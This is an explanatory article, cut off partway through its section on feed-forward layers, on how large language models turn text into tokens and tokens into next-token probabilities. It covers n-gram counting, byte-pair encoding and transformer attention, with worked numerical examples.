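# How large language models predict the next token

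## What is a language model, and what does it predict?

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every item that could come next. In current models these items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Older models used whole words or single letters. A large language model is a language model built as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models.

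*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates the task with the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Most people would expect "blue", "green" or "clear" next, and nobody would expect "refrigerator". A language model assigns a probability to each of these words, including "refrigerator". If $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ are the items so far (the context) and $V$ is the fixed list of all possible items (the vocabulary), the model outputs a probability $P(x \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ for each $x$ in $V$. These probabilities are nonnegative and sum to one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the model outputs a list of 50,000 probabilities. Picking one token from that list is a separate step.

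These probabilities describe text, and facts about the world affect them only by shaping what people write. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) treat the target as how text continues across all the text that exists, online or on paper, which developers approximate with a very large sample. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example prompt "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named". Text that starts this way usually continues with Kate Winslet's name, so a good predictor of text also gives the correct answer. The same predictor would favour a false continuation where people usually write one.

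### From the next word to the whole text

Next-word probabilities fix the probability of an entire text, through the chain rule of probability:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and assumes nothing about language. Take the four words "the cat sat down", with invented numbers:

| Context | Next word | Probability | Product so far |
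|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | the | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| the | cat | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| the cat | sat | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| the cat sat | down | 0.2 | 0.00001 |

A text therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance of beginning with these four words. To calculate the chance that it also stops there, the vocabulary must include an end mark. If the end mark has a probability of 0.3 after "down", the complete sentence has a probability of 0.000003. Dividing the probability of all four words, 0.00001, by that of the first three, 0.00005, gives back the 0.2 for "down". Next-word probabilities can therefore be calculated from the probabilities of whole texts, and vice versa, so a model of either holds the same information.

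Whole-text probabilities were useful long before chatbots. A speech recogniser has to decide between "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish", which sound alike, and a language model gives the first a far higher probability. (Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store, so in practice software adds their logarithms.)

Predicting text from left to right is a choice, since the chain rule holds for any order. Baptista and colleagues also describe models that fill gaps using the words on both sides, and diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once. Most large language models still predict from left to right.

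### Building a model by counting

The simplest way to get next-word probabilities is to count. A bigram model (a bigram is a pair of neighbouring words) ignores all of the context except the last word and estimates

$$P(w_t \mid w_{t-1}) = \frac{C(w_{t-1} w_t)}{C(w_{t-1})}$$

where $C$ is the number of occurrences in some body of text, the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin use a corpus of three sentences. The first is "I am Sam", the second is "Sam I am", and the third is "I do not like green eggs and ham". Each sentence also gets a start mark and an end mark. The word "I" occurs three times, twice before "am" and once before "do", so "am" gets 2/3 after "I" and "do" gets 1/3. The rest of the model is just as small:

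| Last word | Possible next words |
|---|---|
| (start) | I 2/3, Sam 1/3 |
| I | am 2/3, do 1/3 |
| am | Sam 1/2, (end) 1/2 |
| Sam | I 1/2, (end) 1/2 |
| do, not, like, green, eggs, and, ham | one successor each, with probability 1 |

This table is a complete language model. It gives "I am Sam" a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9. "I am" is not one of the three sentences in the corpus, but it gets a probability of 2/9 because all of its pairs occur there. "I like ham" gets zero because "like" never follows "I" in the corpus. The model therefore gives some probability to new sentences made of overlapping pairs from its corpus, but it also rules out many sentences that are good English.

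The entries become more informative with more text. Jurafsky and Martin also count word pairs in 9,332 queries to a system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley. "Want" occurs 927 times and is followed by "to" 608 times, so the estimated probability of "to" after "want" is 0.66. Some of the probabilities reflect grammar, such as the tendency of verbs to follow "to". Others reflect the users' preferences, since they wanted Chinese food more often than English food.

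Counting models predate the computers that could make much use of them. In 1913 the mathematician Andrei Markov sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and calculated how the previous one or two letters changed the odds for the next. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) used such statistics to generate text, with a method that requires only books. A person opens a book at random and writes down a letter, then turns to another page, reads until that letter appears, and writes down the letter after it. The person then repeats the process with the new letter.

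When Shannon chose each letter based on the previous two, he got strings like "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT". When he chose each word based on the previous word, he got "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". He noticed that the samples resembled English over about twice the range he had used to construct them. He wrote that it would be interesting to go further, but that the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

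### Why counting fails for long contexts

Computers removed the labour, and a longer context improves prediction. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment with 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, scored by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were guessing among 100 equally likely words. A model with no context scored 962 on new articles, a bigram model 170, and a trigram model, which uses the previous two words, 109.

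*N*-gram models predict the next word from the previous $n-1$ words, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the realistic limit at $n$ = 4 or 5. A trigram model ($n$ = 3) uses only two words, which is very little context. In its example, "London is the biggest city in", a trigram model's input is only "city in", which contains nothing that points to England.

A larger $n$ is difficult to use because there are so many possible sequences. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, from a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 844 million different pairs and 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> different four-word sequences, and Shakespeare wrote almost none of them. A four-word model of Shakespeare therefore has few continuations to choose from. "It cannot be" has only six in the corpus, and one of the sentences that Jurafsky and Martin generated this way, "It cannot be but so", comes directly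 from *King John*.

Even a very large corpus lacks most of the long sequences found in new text. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, indexed the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, and compared it with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after it was collected. They used newer text because a quarter of the documents they sampled from the Pile's own validation set (text held out from training) shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, a sign of duplicates. In the newer text, 5% of token pairs were absent from the Pile, as were 98% of ten-token sequences and, to the nearest percent, all hundred-token sequences. A model that predicted by counting what followed the last ten tokens in the Pile would therefore find no examples about 98% of the time. With smaller corpora, even short sequences are often missing.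 *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that 31% of three-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia text did not appear in the training data.

One remedy is to use as much context as the corpus allows. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus and counts which tokens follow it there. A table of all five-token sequences in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would fill 28 terabytes, so the system counts on demand from a sorted index of the text. It gave the true next token a probability above one half for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a five-token model. When the match covered at least 15 tokens of context, the figure was above 75%. Long contexts are therefore very informative, but counting can seldom use them because long matches are rare. The median match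 covered six tokens.

One older way to handle the zeros is to back off to a shorter context when the longer one never occurred. Another is to move some probability to unseen sequences, and the crudest way to do this is to add one to every count. In the restaurant corpus, adding one cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, because so many pairs never occurred and each now gets a share of the probability.

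Even with these fixes, a count table has a deeper fault. It treats every word as unrelated to every other, so its entries for "cat" have no effect on its entries for "dog".

### From tables to neural networks

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) addressed this fault in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. They argued that someone who has read "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should find "A dog was running in a room" almost as plausible, because the words play similar roles. Their model gives each word in the vocabulary a vector, an ordered list of numbers (between 30 and 100 in the experiments). A neural network takes the vectors of the last few words and computes a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts the vectors and the rest of the network together, so words with similar uses tend to end up with similar vectors. Because the network computes a smooth function,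 similar vectors give similar probabilities. Training on the sentence about the cat therefore also raises the probability of many similar sentences, including the one about the dog.

The approach also avoids the rapid growth in table size. A table of all ten-word sequences from a 100,000-word vocabulary would need about 10<sup>50</sup> entries. The network's size grows only in proportion to the vocabulary and to the length of the context. By the paper's formula, its largest news model, with five words of context and a vocabulary of 17,964, had about 12 million adjustable numbers. A table of all six-word sequences from the same vocabulary would need roughly 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> entries.

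On the Brown corpus, about a million words of varied English, the best counting model had a test perplexity of 312. The neural network had a perplexity of 276 alone and 252 when its probabilities were averaged with those of a trigram model. Increasing the context from two words to four improved the network but not the counting models. On 14 million words of news, the gap was smaller, with the best counting model at 117 and the neural model at 109. Training the network on the news text took about three weeks on 40 processors.

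Later networks extended the context beyond five words. Recurrent networks did this first, by carrying a running summary from word to word. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, in which each position can draw information directly from any earlier one. OpenAI's GPT series (short for "generative pre-trained transformer") used this design for next-token prediction and grew from about 117 million adjustable numbers in 2018 to 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later. Context grew too. Baptista and colleagues give 4,096 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and up to 128,000 for later Llama models. These models still output a probability for each possible next item, as the three-sentence table did.

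The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed when people use the model. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, and they differ for every input. The network uses the same weights at every position in a text. Baptista and colleagues point out that separate weights for each position would require far more training data and storage.

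CSET explains training with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The network receives "Mary" and computes a probability for each possible next word. The training program compares this output with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the weights slightly to make "had" more probable. It then does the same with "Mary had", and so on through an enormous amount of text. When people use the trained model, this comparison no longer takes place, and a prompt changes the network's activations but not its weights.

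### The model and the chat product

A chatbot combines this function with software that puts the conversation into a single sequence, runs the model, picks a token from the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes the model as generally one part of a larger system that also searches the web, runs specialised computations and calls other programs. When a chatbot quotes this morning's news, it is usually because a search tool has placed an article in the context.

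The model in a chat product has also been trained further, so that it responds to requests as an assistant would. A model trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text continues whatever text it receives. In an example from CSET, the line "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit" makes working code a likely continuation, since code usually follows a sentence like that. The request "Please write a Python function" would be less likely to produce working code, because the text after a request on a web page is often something other than the answer.

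## How does text become tokens?

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens for the network to process and joins the network's output tokens back into text. Developers build it from a sample of text before they train the network, and they normally don't change it afterward.

If tokens were whole words, any fixed list of tokens would leave some words out. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addresses this problem in machine translation, where networks usually had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. In a sample of 100 German words from outside the 50,000 most common in the training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A word-level model can't output a compound that isn't on its list, such as "Abwasserbehandlungsanlage" (sewage treatment plant), even if the list includes "Abwasser", "Behandlung" and "Anlage". A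 longer list only helps a little, because German speakers keep making new compounds.

Single-character tokens can represent any text, but they make the sequence much longer. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a model from Alibaba, at 4.35 bytes of English per token. An English letter or space takes one byte, so the same text in single characters would be more than four times as long. The network computes at every position, so the total computation grows by at least the same factor, and a context of fixed length holds less text.

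### Byte-pair encoding

Most large language models use one token for a common word and several for a rare one. The standard way to choose the tokens is byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich and colleagues adapted from a 1994 compression algorithm. It starts with single characters as tokens and counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a sample of text. It then merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever that pair occurs, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

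Their paper has a small example, in which the sample contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Their code also adds a mark to the end of each word. Without that mark, the first four merges are:

| Merge | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | l o w, l o w e r, n e w e s t, w i d e s t |
| e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
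| es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

The pair "e" + "s" occurs six times in "newest" and three times in "widest", for a total of nine. The pair "s" + "t" also occurs nine times, so the program needs a fixed rule to break the tie at the first step, such as taking the pair it found first. The third step has another tie, between "l" + "o" and "o" + "w". Neither tie matters much here. For example, starting with "s" + "t" also leads to "est", and only the leftover piece is different ("st" instead of "es").

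The recount after each merge matters. At the start, "w" + "e" occurs 8 times, more often than "l" + "o". Six of those occurrences are in "newest", so merging "e" with "s" leaves only the two in "lower".

The four merges add four tokens to the ten letters in the sample, for a vocabulary of 14, and shorten the sample from 79 tokens to 47. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "lowest", which never occurs in the sample, goes from "l o w e s t" to "l o w es t", "l o w est", "lo w est" and finally the two tokens "low est". By the chain rule, the model's probability for this tokenization of "lowest" is the probability of "low" times the probability of "est" after "low".

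The algorithm uses only frequency, so many of its splits make no grammatical sense, even though "est" is an English suffix. Tokenizers differ because they are built from different text samples and have different vocabulary sizes. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens in Claude and five in Gemini or Grok.

### Bytes, spaces and special tokens

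A tokenizer that starts from letters still fails on any character missing from its sample, such as a new emoji. Most current tokenizers start from bytes instead. Computers store all text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. A vocabulary that contains all 256 byte values can represent any text, using one token per byte in the worst case. That worst case is rare for common scripts. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8 has merged tokens for 99.4% of the Chinese characters in ordinary text.

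Before merging, most tokenizers use simple rules to separate words, numbers and punctuation, so that few tokens span two words. A space usually goes with the word after it, which makes "cat" and " cat" two different tokens. Each token has a number. In a guide to gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI (2025) gives the encoding of "2 + 2 = 4." as

17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13

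Here 17 is the digit 2, 659 is a space and a plus sign, and 220 is a space by itself. The numbers are only labels, and the network uses each one to look up a vector called an embedding, which the next section describes.

Special tokens mark structure and do not come from merging. In gpt-oss, token 200006 marks the start of a message, and the speaker's role (such as "user" or "assistant") comes right after it. Token 200008 marks the start of the message's content, and token 200007 marks its end. When the model outputs token 200002, its answer is complete and the software stops running the model. Many tokenizers also have an end-of-text token, which separates documents in the training data and serves the same purpose as the end mark in the three-sentence corpus.

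Vocabularies have grown a lot. Llama 2 (2023) had 32,000 tokens, according to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026). The sizes below come from *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026). Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam found that DeepSeek-V4 still has the ordinary vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3.

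| Model | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | about 129,000 |
| GLM-4.7 | 154,880 |
| gpt-oss | 201,088 |
| Qwen3.8 | 248,320 |
| Gemma 4 | 262,144 |

A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens but needs more weights, since every token has its own vectors. In gpt-oss, these vectors take up 1.16 billion weights, which is 1% of the larger model and nearly 6% of the smaller one. A big vocabulary is therefore easier to fit in a big model, where it takes up a smaller share of the weights.

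### Counting letters and spelling

The network receives each token as a number, not as letters, so it has to learn from its training text how each token is spelled. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.8 correctly spelled out every English word it was given. But when it had to answer immediately, it was right only 21% of the time at inserting letters into words and 37% at substituting them. Its average over 14 tasks with letters and words rose from 75% to 89% when it could write out intermediate steps first. Writing a word out letter by letter puts each letter into the context as a separate token.

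There is weaker evidence that tokens cause models to miscount letters, though people often blame them for wrong answers about the number of r's in "strawberry". *CharBench* (2025) tested leading models on many character tasks and reports average accuracies of 43.6% and 32.3% on some of them. In counting tasks, whether the answer was right had little to do with how the word was split and more to do with the word's length and the true count. Tokens mattered more for finding a letter's position, where models did worse if the letter was inside a long token.

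Zhang and colleagues also retrained Qwen3.8 to read single bytes, so that tokens no longer hid the spelling. Without intermediate steps, this version scored only 25% to 37% on counting, locating and reversing Chinese characters, compared with 6% to 23% for the original. Tokens therefore make these tasks harder, but even a model that receives every character separately is bad at counting without intermediate steps.

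### Arithmetic on split numbers

Tokenizers also differ in how they split numbers. Qwen models use one token per digit, while gpt-oss and recent Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits and must split longer ones. Splitting from the left turns 1234 into 123 and 4, and 123456 into 123 and 456, so the token "123" means 123 tens in one case and 123 thousands in the other. Splitting from the right avoids this. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which grouping digits from the right improved integer arithmetic by up to 20%. Some newer models split from the right, including Arcee's Trinity Large, which splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567 (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

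Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) that the tokens a model outputs matter more than the ones it reads. They trained small networks from scratch to add three-digit numbers. Networks that read and wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, and the best ones got every test sum right. Networks that read and wrote each number as one token often failed to learn well, and the best ones averaged 85%. These networks had to get all three digits right in a single step, and got no partial credit in training if only two were right.

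They also trained networks with one format for input and the other for output, and how training progressed depended mostly on the output format. The effect on final scores is less clear. The best networks with single digits in and whole numbers out averaged 98.9%, and the best with the reverse arrangement averaged 98.6%. Numbers in the experiment were written backwards, units first, so the networks could carry in the same direction as they wrote. Ordinary models don't have this advantage.

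For short sums in full-size models, it seems to make little difference whether numbers are split into single digits or multi-digit tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 100% on simple addition for Llama 3, which has multi-digit tokens, and 98.5% for Gemma 2, which uses single digits.

### Why some languages need more tokens

Merges follow frequency, so languages that are rare in the tokenizer's sample get few merges and their text breaks into more pieces. Arimbur and colleagues compared 2,009 sentences in English with professional translations into the languages of India. The table gives the number of tokens for each token of the English version:

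| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 and V4 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer removes most of the gap for Hindi but none of it for Santali. Sarvam-30B, which an Indian company built for Indian languages, stays at 2.5 or below for all 25 combinations of language and script in the study. Script is only part of the explanation, since Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still needs 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English with every tokenizer. How developers allocate the vocabulary matters as well as its size. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports that a version with 65,536 entries needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's 200,000-entry tokenizer on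 50 languages, and a version with 262,144 entries did so on 172.

Companies charge by the token and measure context in tokens. If a language needs five times as many tokens for the same text, that text costs five times as much to process, and only a fifth as much fits in the context. Accuracy is also lower in languages that split into more tokens. *The Token Tax* (2025) found this for all ten models and five subjects it tested. It is unclear how much of this the tokenizer causes, because these languages also have less training text.

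### Glitch tokens

The text used to build a tokenizer can be quite different from the text used to train the network. If a string is common in the first and rare in the second, it gets its own token, but training hardly ever adjusts that token's vector. Such tokens, called glitch tokens, can produce very odd outputs. The best-known one is "SolidGoldMagikarp", from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior* describes " davidjl", which GPT-4 repeated as "jndl" or "jspb". It probably comes from the name of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together.

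Merging can produce neglected tokens even if the two texts are the same. In the example with "lowest", the tokens "es" and "lo" stay in the vocabulary, but after the fourth merge neither appears in the sample, because every "es" is now part of "est" and every "lo" is part of "low". Tang and colleagues found a real case in Qwen3.8, where the glitch token "rastructure" is an intermediate step in forming "Infrastructure".

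Newer models still have the problem. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word for "people". Tang and colleagues tested every token of ten open models and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this measure, 12% of Qwen3.8's tokens are glitches, and the highest share among the other models is 19.5%. This definition is much broader than the one behind the famous cases, and for 15% to 29% of the flagged tokens, the model failed only to count the characters.

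Replacing each glitch token with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same string fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average, without any change to the network. This is good evidence that the tokens themselves are at fault. One of the fixed tokens was "fortawesome", the name behind an icon library, which a model had described as a game about building forts.

### Models that read bytes

A network can avoid all this by reading bytes without a tokenizer, but its sequences are then about four times as long. One solution is to group the bytes inside the model. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) starts a new group, called a patch, where the next byte is hard to predict, as it often is at the start of a word. A small network turns each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and another small network turns the result back into bytes.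 Predictable stretches of text form long patches, so they take less computation. The model matched token-based models in tests with up to 8 billion weights and 4 trillion bytes of training text.

H-Net learns the boundaries together with the rest of the network. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a later extension, explains that one part of the network gives each byte a probability of starting a new chunk, and the main network processes only one vector per chunk. The process can repeat, so two stages that each shorten the sequence by a factor of three shorten it by a factor of nine overall. In the original paper, *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), one version learned chunks averaging 4.7 bytes, about the length of an ordinary English token. Comparing models with equal training data and computation, the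 paper reports larger gains on Chinese, computer code and DNA than on English.

This matching matters because a byte model and a token model that look alike can differ in how much text they process and how much computation they use. Their scores also need converting to a common unit, usually bits per byte, which measures prediction error per byte of text.

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte models without any built-in grouping, at sizes from 200 million to 3 billion weights. The byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of weights, but worse than token models given the same amount of computation. On the same kind of test of manipulating letters and words that Qwen3.8 took, the byte models scored over 99%, against 70% to 81% for the token models. The byte models also seem to form something like tokens by themselves. Averaging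 the vectors within short stretches of text in 7 of one byte model's 28 layers barely changed its performance, while the same treatment badly damaged a token model.

Developers can also convert a finished model to use bytes. To make their byte version of Qwen3.8, which has 27 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues deleted every merged token from the vocabulary, keeping the 256 bytes and a set of special and reserved entries. They then trained the network further for about a week on eight processors. Without intermediate steps, the byte version came within three percentage points of the original on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge, and lost about five points on a Chinese exam. Its score on the letter and word tasks rose from 75% to 84%. It also lost some knowledge of Chinese characters. Its accuracy at picking out characters that sound alike fell from 96.5% to 57.5%, probably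 because it had to relearn each character as three bytes. Each step took as long as before but produced only one byte, so on the same hardware it wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed.

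## How does the network turn tokens into probabilities?

Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good model should give "Austin" a high probability, because Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. The example below treats each of the prompt's eight words as a single token. The network has to turn these eight tokens into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

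Most large language models turn tokens into probabilities with a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translation, with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Current language models are usually decoder-only transformers. They look up a vector for each token, update the vectors in a stack of layers, and compare the last token's final vector with a vector for each possible next token.

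Most of the numbers below describe Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta whose dimensions appear in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is no longer a leading model, but its design is simple and many later models share most of it.

### Embeddings and positions

The network first looks up each token in a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's row is its embedding, which in Llama 3 8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The prompt becomes eight vectors. Both occurrences of "the" get the same vector, because the lookup depends only on the token itself.

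The embeddings contain no information about word order. Later steps compute weighted sums over the tokens, and a sum is the same in any order, so "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" would be hard to tell apart. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding a second vector to each embedding, made from sines and cosines of the token's position. They also tried position vectors set by training, which worked about equally well.

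Llama and many other models use rotary position embeddings instead. These act on the vectors that the network compares during attention (explained below), not on the token embeddings. The network splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose a pair turns by 10 degrees per position. "Dallas" is the seventh token, so its arrow turns by 70 degrees, and the arrow for "is", the eighth, turns by 80. The comparison depends on the angle between the two arrows, which the rotation changes by 10 degrees. The change would be the same if the two words were at positions 107 and 108. The comparison therefore reflects how far apart two tokens are, wherever they occur in the text. Some pairs turn quickly and others slowly, which lets the network distinguish both short and long distances.

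### The residual stream

Each position keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers from the first layer to the last. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each block computes a new vector from the stream and adds it to the stream:

$$r \leftarrow r + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(r)), \qquad r \leftarrow r + \text{FeedForward}(\text{norm}(r))$$

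Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so the final vector at each position is the token's embedding plus the outputs of 64 blocks.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one block adds stays for later blocks unless one of them cancels it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks. At a few tokens, the 14th block adds very large values to a handful of the numbers in the stream. These values remain until the 70th and 72nd blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign.

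According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream starts with hardly any information beyond the token at that position, and by the last layer a single matrix multiplication can extract the prediction. In the example, the vector at the last position starts as the embedding of "is" and must end up favouring "Austin".

Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers goes straight from the embedding of the current token to a prediction, so it cannot use earlier tokens. At best, it can reproduce a bigram table, like the one for the three-sentence corpus. It would give the same probabilities after every "is", whether the text was about Dallas or dinner.

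The "norm" in the formulas is normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before a block uses it. Llama models use a version called RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and $\lVert h \rVert$ is its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes about (0.85, 1.13), and so does (30, 40). The blocks therefore get inputs of a steady size even when the stream grows. (The network also multiplies each entry by a weight, which the formula leaves out.)

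### Attention

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies the normalised vector at every position by three weight matrices. This gives each position a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, which in Llama 3 8B have 128 numbers each. The head then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and uses the results to average the values:

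$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors point in similar directions. $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of position $j$ in the average for position $i$. The weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

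Papers usually write the same calculation for all positions at once:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. $M$ is the causal mask, a table with 0 where position $i$ may use position $j$ and minus infinity where $j$ comes after $i$. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get no weight.

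A small head can be worked out by hand. Take the third token of the prompt, "of". The mask leaves it three positions to draw on: "the", "capital" and "of" itself. Suppose keys and queries have four numbers, so that $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and the query at "of" is (1, 1, 1, 1). With invented keys, the calculation is:

| Token | Key | Dot product | Scaled score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
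| capital | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| of | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| the | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each one by this sum gives the weights. If the values are (2, 0) for "capital", (0, 2) for "of" and (1, 1) for "the", the head's output is 0.665 × (2, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or (1.42, 0.58). One more weight matrix turns this output into a vector the same length as the residual stream, and the network adds that vector to the stream at "of".

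Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores would be 4, 2 and 0, and "capital" would get a weight of 0.867. The effect is larger in real heads. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 128 entries, typical dot products would be around 11 in size, and the softmax would often give nearly all the weight to one token. They suspected that this would also slow training, because small changes to the scores would then have almost no effect on the weights.

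Llama 3 8B has 32 heads in each layer, or 1,024 in total. A single head produces only one weighted average per position, but several heads can collect different information from different places. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads of a layer act independently, each adding its own vector to the stream. In their analysis, a head's queries and keys determine where information comes from, while its values and output matrix determine what it copies and how this changes the stream.

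In the Dallas prompt, one head at "is" could give most of its weight to "Dallas" and another to "capital". The values come from the residual stream, so a head in a middle layer can also copy what earlier layers added at those positions. For example, if an earlier layer added information about Texas at "Dallas", the head can copy that to "is".

Some tokens get a large share of the attention weight in many heads whatever they mean, so the weights can be a misleading measure of how relevant each token is. Sun and colleagues concluded that these "attention sinks" help adjust how much different heads contribute and push some heads towards nearby words. The researchers could suppress the sinks without making models worse at predicting text.

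### Feed-forward layers and neurons

After attention has brought information to a position, the feed-forward block processes it there. Each layer has its own weights for this. The original version is

$$\text{FF}(h) = \max(0, hW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

where $h$ is the normalised vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are vectors of weights. The maximum replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, the two multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, and the block could only compute linear functions of its input.

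The same formula can be written as a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FF}(h) = \sum_i a_i v_i + b_2, \qquad a_i = \max(0, h \cdot k_i + b_{1,i})$$

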